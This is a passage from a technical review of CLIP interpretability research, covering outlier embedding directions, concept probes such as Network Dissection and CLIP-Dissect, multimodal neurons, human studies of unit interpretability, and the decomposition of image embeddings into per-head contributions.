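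Each $v_i$ is a direction in the embedding space, and the directions are perpendicular to one another. The vector $u_i$ lists how much the direction contributes to each class's score, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the contribution. With $h^{(n)}$ for the embedding of image *n* out of *N*, the importance of a direction is

$$\text{Importance}(i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\cos(v_i, h^{(n)})\right|$$

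In the robust zero-shot models, one direction typically scored orders of magnitude higher than most of the others. Fine-tuning usually lowered its score. The models trained on ImageNet labels had no such direction, and in the ImageNet-Captions models a few directions scored only slightly higher than the rest.

The average class sentence can explain much of this. Write each row of $W$ as $t_c = n + d_c$, where $n$ is the average over the $C$ classes and the deviations $d_c$ add up to zero. Then

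$$W^\top W = C\,nn^\top + \sum_c d_c d_c^\top$$

The squared singular values of $W$ are the eigenvalues of this matrix, and they add up to 1,000 because each row has length 1. If the class sentences have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, about what Levi and Gilboa's measurements imply for captions, the term with $n$ accounts for 500 of the 1,000. All of that lies in a single direction, so the largest singular value is at least 22. In a 512-number embedding, the squared singular values for the other 511 directions add up to at most 500, so their typical singular value is about 1. The direction with the largest singular value must therefore be close to that of the average class sentence, unless the deviations are also concentrated in one direction.

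Such a direction can do little to distinguish between classes, even if it has the highest importance, much like a coordinate with the same value in every text. An image's position along it mainly reflects how closely the image resembles the average class sentence, as with the robot photographer's bad frame.

In a classifier trained on labels, adding the same vector to every row of $W$ leaves the predictions unchanged, so the training loss doesn't favour a large shared average. The ImageNet-Captions models are hard to reconcile with this account, because their classifiers also consist of sentence embeddings. Either their class sentences share a smaller average or their images stay close to zero along it. The cosine between the most important direction and the average sentence embedding would settle this for each model, but Crabbé and colleagues don't report it.

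They also set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest. Removing 80% of them had little effect on accuracy or robustness. The 2023 version presented this as evidence that a few privileged directions explain CLIP's robustness. However, the same was true of the fine-tuned and supervised models, and the published version acknowledges that it is not necessarily a sign of robustness. The experiment also removes the largest singular value last, so it can't show how well CLIP would perform if only its most important direction were removed.

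### Textures along the most important direction

To find out what these directions encode, Crabbé and colleagues used Broden, a collection of 63,305 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. For each concept, they took the images that contain it and an equal number that don't, projected all the embeddings onto a direction and ranked the images by the result.

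They measure how good a ranking is by its average precision. For each image that contains the concept, they calculate what fraction of the images ranked that high or higher contain the concept, and then they average these fractions. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one about 0.5. They count a concept as encoded in a direction if the average precision is at least 0.9.

| Encoder and training data | Best concepts along the most important direction, zero-shot | Best concept after fine-tuning |
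|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | meshed 0.95, perforated 0.93, flecked 0.91 | tennis court 1.00 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | meshed 0.92, flecked 0.92, perforated 0.92 | martial arts gym 0.95 |
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | knitted 0.95, chequered 0.91, wheat field 0.87 | mountain pass 0.99 |
| ResNet-101, OpenAI | moon bounce 0.99, inflatable bounce game 0.99, ball pit 0.91 | flight of stairs 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | temple 0.97, courtyard 0.95, cabana 0.94 | book stand 0.97 |
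| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | stained 0.89, scaly 0.86, cracked 0.85 | flood 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | jail cell 0.84, gift shop 0.83, manhole 0.82 | carousel 0.98 |

Crabbé and colleagues interpret the zero-shot results as generic texture information, which fine-tuning replaces with more concrete concepts. They see regular alternating patterns as common to the OpenAI models' concepts, including the colour contrasts of a ball pit. The results for the two OpenAI vision transformers are strikingly similar. But the LAION-400M model's concepts are buildings rather than textures, and no concept in the last two rows reaches the study's threshold of 0.9.

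### What "meshed" may mean

"Meshed" describes a direction, not a coordinate. The published version extends the term "outlier feature" from coordinates to directions. If coordinates 1 and 2 are both large, the embedding's projection onto the direction halfway between their axes, $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt{2}$, is also large. But a finding about an outlier direction doesn't necessarily apply to any coordinate that contributes to it. If the most important direction aligns with the average sentence embedding, it should put most weight on coordinates where text embeddings have large values. In Long-CLIP those are coordinates 134 and 313, while the large coordinate in image embeddings is 93. The direction's label may therefore have little to do with the largest value in an image embedding.

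*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced Broden and took its textures from a separate dataset that labels whole images. Many of Broden's other images show rooms, streets and objects, so textures are easy to separate from them. There are 47 texture classes with an average of 140 images each, so textures make up at most about a tenth of the collection. If the negative images for "meshed" are a random sample of the rest, roughly nine in ten show something other than a texture. A direction that separates surfaces from scenes would then give high scores to "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated" images alike. Using only other textures as negatives would test whether the direction encodes meshes in particular.

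The balanced sets also make detection look better than it would be in the full collection. Suppose 90% of 140 meshed images and 10% of other images score above some cut-off. In a balanced set, 90% of the images above the cut-off are meshed. In all of Broden, 126 meshed images and about 6,300 others score above it, so only 2% of the images above the cut-off are meshed. A direction can therefore pass this probe without meeting the requirement that its value be low when the concept is absent.

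Chance is a smaller problem, except for rare concepts. Bau and colleagues kept any label with at least 10 images, and the 468 scene labels average only 38 images each. There are 184,756 ways to rank 10 positive and 10 negative images, and about 250 of them, or one in 740, give an average precision of 0.9 or more. With 512 independent random directions, about half of all concepts this small would reach that score on at least one direction by luck. With 38 images of each kind, such matches become very rare, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the textures. For a scene such as "moon bounce", one would need to know the number of images before calling luck unlikely.

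The sign of a singular vector is also a convention, since reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves $W$ unchanged. The probe defined by Crabbé and colleagues ranks images from the highest projection to the lowest, so reversing the vector would bring a different set of concepts to the top. Describing the whole direction would require running the probe both ways.

### Many concepts in each direction

Crabbé and colleagues also counted the concepts that pass the threshold in each direction. The average ranged from 3.0 in OpenAI's ResNet-50 to 16.0 in the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B. OpenAI's two base-size vision transformers averaged 14.5 and 14.1. The researchers take these averages as evidence that the directions are highly polysemantic.

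The count overstates how many unrelated concepts share a direction. Broden has no duplicate labels, but "moon bounce" and "inflatable bounce game" name nearly the same thing, and a single property could account for both "meshed" and "perforated". The average also covers all directions, so it doesn't show how many concepts share the most important one.

The same concept also usually matches several directions. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, each of the 512 directions matches 14.5 concepts on average. That makes about 7,400 matches, but they involve only 702 different concepts, so each of these concepts matches about 10 or 11 directions on average. This would be expected if concepts lie at an angle to the tested directions, so that each concept affects many of them.

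The 2023 version presented the number of different concepts a model encodes as a second sign of robustness. OpenAI's zero-shot ResNet-50 encoded 507 concepts, compared with 418 for the supervised model and 311 after fine-tuning. Crabbé and colleagues dropped this claim because of the ImageNet-Captions models and now suggest that the larger number comes from training with language.

### Network Dissection and the choice of axes

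The singular vectors depend on which 1,000 classes the classifier contains. Bau and colleagues instead tested individual units in convolutional networks, using the map of each unit's activity over the image. Their method marks the places where a unit's activity is in the top 0.5% of its values over the whole collection. It then uses intersection over union to compare these places with the pixels that people labelled with each concept. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

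*Interpreting CLIP* had to use a different probe because a coordinate of the final embedding has one value per image and no spatial map. Network Dissection could still probe channels or neurons inside CLIP's encoder, which have a value at each patch.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold of 0.04 as surprisingly low. If the active places and the labelled pixels cover equal areas, a score of 0.04 means that less than 8% of the active area falls on the concept. But large concepts cannot get a high score, because the method marks only 0.5% of places as active. If a concept covers 5% of the area, even a unit that is active only on that concept can score at most 0.1. A unit can also score low because the image collection lacks the right label, as *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) points out.

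Bau and colleagues included a control that is missing from the CLIP study. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that they had trained to recognise places. The rotation preserved the layer's information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. The layer's original axes therefore matched many more concepts than randomly rotated axes did.

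The same control would work for CLIP's embedding. One could subtract the average image embedding, probe all 512 coordinates in both the positive and negative directions, count the concepts they match, and repeat the count after many random rotations. If the original coordinates matched no more concepts than the rotated axes did, there would be no reason to look for meanings in single coordinates. Crabbé and colleagues did not publish such a comparison.

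### Automatic labels from CLIP

People must label the pixels in Broden, and its vocabulary is fixed. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to label neurons in other networks. The method computes the dot product of CLIP's embeddings for every test image and every word in a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. It also records how strongly a neuron responds to each image, then chooses the word whose dot products best match those responses. The recommended score uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and favours words that fit those images better than they fit the top images of other neurons.

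Each output in the final layer of an ImageNet classifier stands for a named class, so descriptions of these outputs can be checked against known answers. CLIP-Dissect chose the right name out of 1,000 for 95% of outputs when the test images came from ImageNet, and for 46% when they came from CIFAR-100. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions a good match in 65.5% of cases on average. The main experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on places, so these figures don't establish accuracy on CLIP's own neurons.

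"Most activating" means the highest value, so for a large negative coordinate, such as one near −1/2, the method selects the images where the value is closest to zero. Reversing the sign selects the most negative images. With either sign, the method always returns 100 top images and a best word, even if the coordinate hardly varies. Oikarinen and Weng discuss using the score to decide whether a neuron is interpretable, and that check is essential here.

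FALCON, a method from *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), bears more directly on large values. It labels the individual numbers in a model's final representation. In a comparison of ResNet-50 models, the researchers considered a number only if, in more than 10 images, it was more than 16 standard deviations above the mean of all values. FALCON crops those images to the most relevant region and uses CLIP to find matching captions among 400 million. It then removes words that also fit images with a similar representation but a low value for that number. For one number, this removed "dog" and "white" and left "shaggy", "coat", "corded" and "komondor", a dog with a corded white coat.

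| ResNet-50 model | Numbers that are very large in more than 10 images |
|---|---|
| BYOL | 25.6% |
| SimCLR | 21.9% |
| MoCo | 17.7% |
| DINO | 16.7% |
| SimSiam | 8.0% |
| SwAV | 6.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 0.7% |

All but the last of these models learned from images without labels or captions. In SimCLR the cut-off was 0.34 in a vector of length 1, so some coordinates of a contrastive model become very large for particular kinds of image. But a coordinate could pass the cut-off without standing for a clear concept. In DINO, for example, coordinate 188 was high for both mushrooms and water towers.

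Pairs of dimensions were often easier to interpret than single ones. In DINO, dimension 763 was high for fly agaric mushrooms and for underwater corals. Images that were also high in dimension 1927 showed morel mushrooms, while those also high in dimension 1007 showed coral reefs. Kalibhat and colleagues argue that groups of dimensions explain much more of a representation than single dimensions do.

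The features that FALCON explains lie on axes that the architecture singles out, unlike CLIP's coordinates, because in a standard ResNet they come from a ReLU followed by an average over the image. Kalibhat and colleagues leave applying FALCON to vision-language models for future work.

### Labelling CLIP with CLIP

Using the same CLIP model as both subject and labeller makes the result partly circular. Take coordinate *j* as the unit to label. Its response to an image is $x_j$, and the match between that image and a word is $x\cdot t$, where $t$ is the word's embedding. Their covariance over the test images is

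$$\text{Cov}(x_j,\; x\cdot t) = \sum_l C_{jl}\, t_l$$

where $C_{jl}$ is the covariance between coordinates *j* and *l* of the images. If the coordinates were uncorrelated, this would be $C_{jj}\,t_j$, and the best word would simply be the one with the largest value at coordinate *j* in its text embedding. The score in CLIP-Dissect is more complicated, but it starts from the same dot products.

A label found this way can still describe CLIP's behaviour, since it identifies words whose scores rise with the coordinate, but it is weak evidence of what the images contain. If CLIP confuses the written word "dog" with a real dog, and a coordinate responds to both, CLIP may label the coordinate "dog" and give scores that match the label on every image, including those that show only the word. CLIP-Dissect can also choose a label for something that none of the test images shows. Using CIFAR-100,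 which has no pictures of dogs, it gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed outputs.

FALCON has a similar problem because it counts a group of numbers as interpretable only if the CLIP embeddings of the top images have a high average cosine. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates textual explanations of neurons, gives the threshold as 0.8. If the numbers under study were CLIP's own coordinates, choosing images with a value of at least 0.34 at one coordinate would by itself contribute at least 0.12 to the cosine between any two of them. Labels from people, or from a model trained separately on different data, would avoid this problem.

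## Studies of single neurons and tests with people

A person can label a neuron by looking at images that activate it, which avoids the circularity of using CLIP to label its own neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues did this for the image encoders of four CLIP models and found neurons for Spider-Man, Donald Trump, Australia and many other subjects. This is the best evidence that single neurons in CLIP can match concepts a person could name.

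Goh and colleagues studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet encoders, not coordinates of the embedding. They worked mainly with RN50x4, a scaled-up ResNet-50 with about 2,560 neurons in that layer. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes are privileged, unlike those of the embedding. Later steps mix all the neurons, so a neuron that responds to spiders will usually affect many coordinates of the embedding.

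### How to find out what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of images through the encoder and look at those that activate the neuron most. Goh and colleagues also made images of written English words to see which words each neuron responds to.

Feature visualisation creates an image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. After many such steps, the image may contain recognisable shapes. If the neuron responds to both faces and written names, the result may be a confusing blend of the two, or it may contain only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore steer the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, by maximising

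$$f(g(x)) + w^\top\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of an earlier layer's activations for image $x$, and $f$ is the rest of the computation up to the neuron. The weights $w$ come from a linear classifier that separates images of the theme from ordinary images, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much each earlier activation affects the neuron, so face-like activations raise the second term only to the extent that they also excite the neuron. Because the researcher chooses the theme, a face made this way is evidence that faces can excite the neuron, but not that they usually do.

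For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues also examined the whole range of activation, from the most negative value to the most positive. They divided it into equal steps and sampled a fixed number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The images came from the same source as CLIP's training data, and the researchers had to check millions of them to find enough for the most extreme steps.

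### The Spider-Man and Donald Trump neurons

Neuron 244 in RN50x4 responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a neuron in a patient's brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name. They call such neurons multimodal. A face neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, responded to photographs of faces but did not respond significantly to drawings or text.

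The evidence for the Spider-Man neuron consists of selected examples. Goh and colleagues studied the Trump neuron more thoroughly, using about 650 hand-labelled images. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. These included caricatures, effigies and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Images of people who had worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated the neuron more weakly.

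The 90% figure doesn't measure how many images of Trump the neuron misses. Suppose a million images include 1,000 related to Trump, and the neuron's response exceeds 30 standard deviations for 100 images. If 95 of those 100 are related to Trump, a response that strong nearly always indicates a related image, but 905 of the 1,000 related images fall below that level. Goh and colleagues noted this limitation and partly addressed it by searching the internet for photographs of various people speaking at a microphone, including Trump, and measuring the neuron's response to each person. They kept only photographs with a clear view of the face, so the test covers easy cases.

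The neuron reaches the very large value of 30 standard deviations only for rare images with related content, unlike coordinate 93 of the ViT-B/32 embedding, which is large for nearly every image.

The neuron's most negative values came from images of musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned Black or gay rights, so Goh and colleagues searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the first ten images for each without checking their activations. These images gave values between about −3 and −6 standard deviations, so the negative response to these two topics also held for images that had not been used to find it.

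However, these negative values come before the ReLU, which turns them all into zero, so −3 and −6 have the same effect on the later steps of the encoder. The embedding's coordinates don't go through a ReLU, so a large negative coordinate contributes to every cosine. Interpretable negative values at a neuron are therefore no reason to expect a negative coordinate to stand for the opposite of something.

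### Neurons with several meanings

Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 38 interpretable and nine polysemantic but partly interpretable, and could not interpret the other three. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%. This accounts for sampling error but not for errors of judgement, since the researchers chose the labels after seeing the images. They also report a qualitative impression that neurons seemed easier to interpret than random directions. Network Dissection's rotation test could measure this.

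Some polysemantic neurons respond to concepts whose names look alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined". They suggest that the model may have failed to distinguish the written words early in training, and that each neuron later came to respond to everything associated with either word. They also say that sharing a neuron might make storage more efficient, as in superposition, and they have not ruled out coincidence.

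A neuron that responds to two kinds of image may be detecting a visual feature they share, so this has to be ruled out before concluding that the neuron has two meanings. Researchers concluded that one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' heads and cars as two separate things, rather than to a shared feature such as the similar look of cats' eyes and headlights, because feature visualisation produced a whole cat's head with whiskers as well as the metal and corners of a car.

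A neuron can also appear to represent different things at different activation strengths. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". The highest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, depended mostly on the ethnicity of the people shown. The top images alone would have suggested that the neuron stands for African countries and hidden what it responds to most of the time.

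Many concepts have no neuron of their own. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood. But OpenAI reports that the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination such as "California" plus "city". Most people CLIP recognises also lack their own neuron, and the model represents them with several related neurons. Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. Every model had an Australia neuron, but only some had one for the United Kingdom. In the others, a Europe neuron seemed to cover the United Kingdom.

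Combinations of a few neurons still carry a lot of information. Goh and colleagues trained a linear ImageNet classifier that used an average of only three neurons per class. The right class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 56.4% of images, which is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5% expected by chance. They also estimated which neurons contribute to CLIP's score for sentences such as "I feel jealous". Jealousy corresponded roughly to a success neuron plus a grumpiness neuron, and boredom to a relaxation neuron plus the grumpiness neuron.

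To check the estimates, they then gave the encoder a blank image and raised the activation of the most important neuron for an emotion. The score of the matching word went up. This is direct evidence that these neurons can affect CLIP's output in the expected way, but it doesn't show that the effect is selective, because the scores of unrelated words may have risen too.

### One neuron for a picture and a written word

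If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on a picture of something else should make the model misclassify the picture. OpenAI's finance neuron, number 1330 in RN50x4, responds to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. Goh and colleagues found that adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog could make the model classify it as a piggy bank.

They tested such typographic attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, placing the text in the same eight positions in each. An attack succeeded if the target class became the most likely, and they excluded images that the model had already assigned to that class. The success rates below are for a linear classifier on CLIP's features.

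| Target class | Text added | How they found the text | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | from a neuron | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | from a search of class names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | from a neuron | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | dollar signs | from a neuron | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Three of these attacks tested predictions based on what a neuron appeared to respond to, and they worked on ordinary photographs unrelated to the target class. This supports a neuron's label much more strongly than a row of matching images does. "Meow" is a particularly good example because the word is neither the class name nor part of it.

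However, the success rates don't prove that the labelled neuron causes the mistake, because added text changes many neurons at once, and several of them may push the classifier towards "piggy bank". One could test this by adding the dollar signs while holding neuron 1330 at its original value. If the attack then failed, and unrelated attacks such as "trash" still worked, the neuron would be necessary for this error.

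A neuron that responds both to pictures of a thing and to words for it is also harder to label. The neuron behind the "trash" attack responds to waste containers, to words such as "garbage", and to necklaces. Even without the necklaces, "waste container" would be too narrow a label, since the neuron can be highly active when no container is present. "Anything associated with waste" fits better. Goh and colleagues compare these neurons to topics in a collection of texts rather than to detectors for a single object.

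### Unusual neurons are not necessarily large

In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) identified six unusual neurons among the 2,048 in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet-50: 631, 658, 838, 1666, 1865 and 1896. They judged a neuron unusual by how it relates to the others, not by the size of its values.

Their method uses feature visualisation to make a few images for each neuron and then records how other neurons respond to them. Write $r_i$ for the list of average responses to the images made for neuron *i*. The distance between neurons *i* and *j* is

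$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(r_i,r_j)}{2}}$$

Two neurons are close if their images produce similar patterns of response. An outlier-detection algorithm finds neurons that are more isolated than their nearest neighbours. The distance depends only on an angle, so multiplying all the responses in a list by ten would not change it. A neuron with an equally large response to every image would make the lists more alike, so this method is not suited to finding the equivalent of coordinate 93.

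The most isolated of the six outlier neurons, 1865, responded to white images and white backgrounds. Bykov and colleagues could not conclude that any of the other five was undesirable, and said they appeared to detect rare but natural concepts. They separately found a group of five neurons that responded to explicit sexual content by inspecting a map of the whole layer. None of these was among the six outliers.

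The method led to clearer discoveries in networks trained on ImageNet labels. Neuron 154 of a ResNet-18 seemed to respond to Chinese characters, which appear as watermarks on some ImageNet photographs. Bykov and colleagues tested this with 998 photographs, each with and without a random string of Chinese characters. The neuron's activation was higher for a random watermarked image than for a random clean one 94% of the time. A similar test of the white-background neuron in CLIP could place the same objects on white and on coloured backgrounds.

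### How top images can mislead

Neuron 744 in CLIP's ResNet-50 responds to *Star Wars*, but its top images from ImageNet don't show this because ImageNet contains no suitable pictures. Bykov and colleagues identified the subject from synthesised images and from text chosen to match the neuron. A coordinate of the embedding could be misread in the same way if the images used to examine it differ from CLIP's training data.

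Even with suitable images, the most extreme ones may be unrepresentative. The "Siberian husky" output of an ImageNet classifier has a known meaning, but the image with the highest value belongs to the class "dogsled" and contains several dogs. Bykov and colleagues, who give this example, therefore divide the collection into blocks and take the top image from each, which gives strong but less extreme examples. For this classifier, blocks of 50 images gave distances between outputs that agreed best with independent measures of how closely the class names are related.

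Another difficulty is that things occur together in photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) points out that the top images for a neuron that responds to feathers would probably all show birds, so an observer couldn't tell whether the neuron responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. Images of a feather boa and a plucked chicken would help the observer decide.

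Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences that most activated a neuron in the BERT language model seemed to share a clear theme, but the same neuron's top sentences from a different collection of texts suggested another theme. A label therefore needs testing on a collection from a different source.

Top images also cover only one end of the range. Bykov and colleagues say researchers usually focus on high values because networks often use functions such as ReLU, which remove negative values. That reason doesn't apply to the embedding, so studying a coordinate requires a set of images from each end, and preferably some from the middle.

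Galleries of the images with the lowest and highest values can still mislead if the coordinate is nearly constant. Suppose a coordinate lies between −0.62 and −0.52 for every image, with plain pictures at the low end and cluttered ones at the high end. The galleries would look coherent, but clutter would explain only the variation within that range of 0.1, not why the coordinate is always near −0.57.

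Synthesised images do not depend on a collection, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that feature visualisations are not guaranteed to be reliable and can mislead. Gradient ascent can produce any arrangement of pixels that raises the activation, including ones very unlike photographs. Goh and colleagues also had trouble making feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models and could not identify why.

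The difficulty is greater with vision transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the usual procedure gave incoherent images for them. An existing modification produces clearer images, but it adds so much noise at each step that they consider it effectively a random search, so they left transformers out of their tests of synthesised images. Most of the evidence from feature visualisation therefore concerns CLIP's ResNets rather than its more widely used transformers.

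### A controlled test of single units

To measure how well people understand a unit, Zimmermann and colleagues asked them to predict its response to new images. Each trial showed nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine from the opposite extreme. Between them were two new images, one from each extreme, and the participant chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants didn't have to name a concept and weren't told which features to look for.

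The study covered nine models, including a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B trained with CLIP's method on 400 million image-text pairs. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each model. These came from layers throughout the convolutional networks and from the MLP layers of the transformers. For each model and each kind of explanation (real or synthesised images), 63 people passed the quality checks, and 30 people saw each unit. Over 1,900 people took part, and the main analysis used 76,000 responses.

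With real images as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest. Few of the differences between models were statistically significant. The two newest architectures, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

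Scale made no practical difference to the scores, across models of 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and training sets of about one million to 400 million images. Superposition might lead one to expect higher scores from larger models, because they can represent more concepts with a separate unit for each. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points between models, so it could have missed smaller ones.

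In both CLIP encoders, units in later layers were considerably easier to interpret than those in early layers. This trend was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. The difference between layers in CLIP helps reconcile its ordinary average interpretability with the findings of Goh and colleagues, who looked only at the last convolutional layer. The result can't be extended to the embedding itself, because the test didn't include the final projection or its coordinates.

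Synthesised images helped people less than real ones for every model tested, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. However, that model's synthesised images were clearly more useful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

### What happens away from the extremes

The 80% accuracy was measured only on images that ranked at the very top or bottom for each unit. For 20 trials on a unit, the researchers took the examples from its top 180 images and the new images to be judged from the next 20. These 200 images are the top 0.016% of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. They selected images from the bottom of the ranking in the same way.

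Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on the ordinary ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet-50, but had people judge images with less extreme activations. In the first variant, the images came from around the 99th percentile of activation, a rank of about 12,800. Accuracy fell sharply with real examples and nearly to chance with synthesised ones, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people understood well in the easy test were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder ones.

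The researchers checked whether the harder images formed a separate group with a different meaning, and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no second peak. But the meaning can change even when the distribution is smooth. The Ghana neuron's strong activations were for national symbols and its medium activations were for ethnicity, and Goh and colleagues note that activations usually decline exponentially, without a gap that would mark such a change.

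A label that describes a unit's top images may therefore be correct for those images but useless for most others. This matters when interpreting the value from one ordinary photograph, because that value will rarely be among the unit's top 200.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between the sparseness of a unit's activations and its interpretability score. They had expected that a unit active for only a few images might respond to something specific, which people could recognise more easily. The Trump neuron rarely responds strongly and is easy to name, but rarity alone doesn't identify such neurons.

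The test also doesn't separate units with one meaning from those with several. If the nine examples for a unit include both cats and cars, a participant can correctly choose a new image of a cat over one of a tree, so the score would be high even though the unit is polysemantic. Participants could also do well by noticing a colour or texture they couldn't name. A high score means that people can see what distinguishes the two extremes, but not necessarily that the unit matches a nameable concept.

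The same test would work for the 512 coordinates of CLIP's embedding, with random directions as the control, as in Network Dissection.

### An automated score and a newer human study

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore introduced an interpretability score that needs no human responses and correlates well with the existing human measurements. Another version of the work, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports a further experiment with people that validated the score's predictions. The score reproduces the earlier study's ranking of nine models.

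With such a score, researchers can examine every unit in a model instead of a sample of 84. But the score predicts results on the earlier task, so it probably shares that task's limits. It would not by itself distinguish a monosemantic unit from a polysemantic one whose top images are easy to recognise.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six vision transformers, including CLIP and SigLIP, using two tests that come closer to measuring whether a unit has a meaning. In one, people predict where a feature will be active in a new image. In the other, they describe what the feature represents, and the researchers measure how accurate the description is. The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, so each feature is a direction rather than a single neuron.

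| | Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | individual channels and MLP units | directions from sparse autoencoders |
| Models | nine, two of them CLIP | six transformers, including CLIP and SigLIP |
| Responses analysed | 76,000 | 13,400 |
| People's task | choose the image that activates the unit more | locate the feature in an image, or describe it |
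| Result for CLIP | about the same as other models | less interpretable than a supervised model of similar size |

In the 2026 study, all four models trained without a fixed set of class labels (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were less interpretable than supervised transformers of the same size. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any of the benchmarks. The models ranked similarly on both tests, so the result doesn't depend on whether people had to find a feature or describe it.

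This agrees with the earlier finding that more capable models aren't easier to understand, but it isn't a replication of the test on neurons. The lower result for CLIP could reflect how the model stores information, how well sparse autoencoders recover it, or the change of task. For neurons in a CLIP vision transformer, the 2023 result for ViT-B is still the more direct evidence. People could usually tell the extremes apart, and they did better with neurons in later layers.

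## Tracing the embedding back to heads, neurons and weights

Researchers can calculate how a neuron's activity changes a vision transformer's final embedding, which the images that activate the neuron don't show. They can do this because every layer adds its output to the class token, and the final token is the sum of these additions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the embedding into contributions from each layer, attention head and image patch, then used CLIP's text encoder to find words that describe them.

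### The embedding as a sum

Write $x$ for the class token after the last layer and $x_k$ for the vectors that add up to it, which are the starting class token and the output of every attention and MLP step. The last layer normalisation is an obstacle because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole token, which depends on all the terms at once. But for any one image, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are just two numbers. One can run the image through the encoder, record them and treat them as fixed. With $g$ and $b$ for the learned factors and constants and $W$ for the projection matrix, the embedding before division by length is

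$$y = W^\top\left(g\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+b\right) = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma}\,W^\top(g\odot x_k) \;+\; W^\top\left(b-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,g\right)$$

The last term doesn't belong to any particular layer. Gandelsman and colleagues divide it equally among the attention contributions, which is a convention.

The attention terms can be split further, since each head adds a weighted sum over tokens. In layer $l$, head $h$ contributes the following from token $i$:

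$$c_{l,h,i} = \frac{p_{l,h,i}}{\sigma}\,W^\top\big(g\odot M_{l,h}\,\bar z_i\big)$$

Here $p_{l,h,i}$ is the class token's attention weight on token $i$, $\bar z_i$ is the normalised token, and $M_{l,h}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. Summing over tokens gives the head's contribution, and summing over heads and layers gives the patch's. Each contribution is a vector in the embedding space, and its dot product with a caption's embedding is the amount it adds to that caption's score, before dividing by length.

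These are only direct contributions. If layer 5 changes a patch token and a head in layer 22 passes the change to the class token, the effect counts toward layer 22's contribution.

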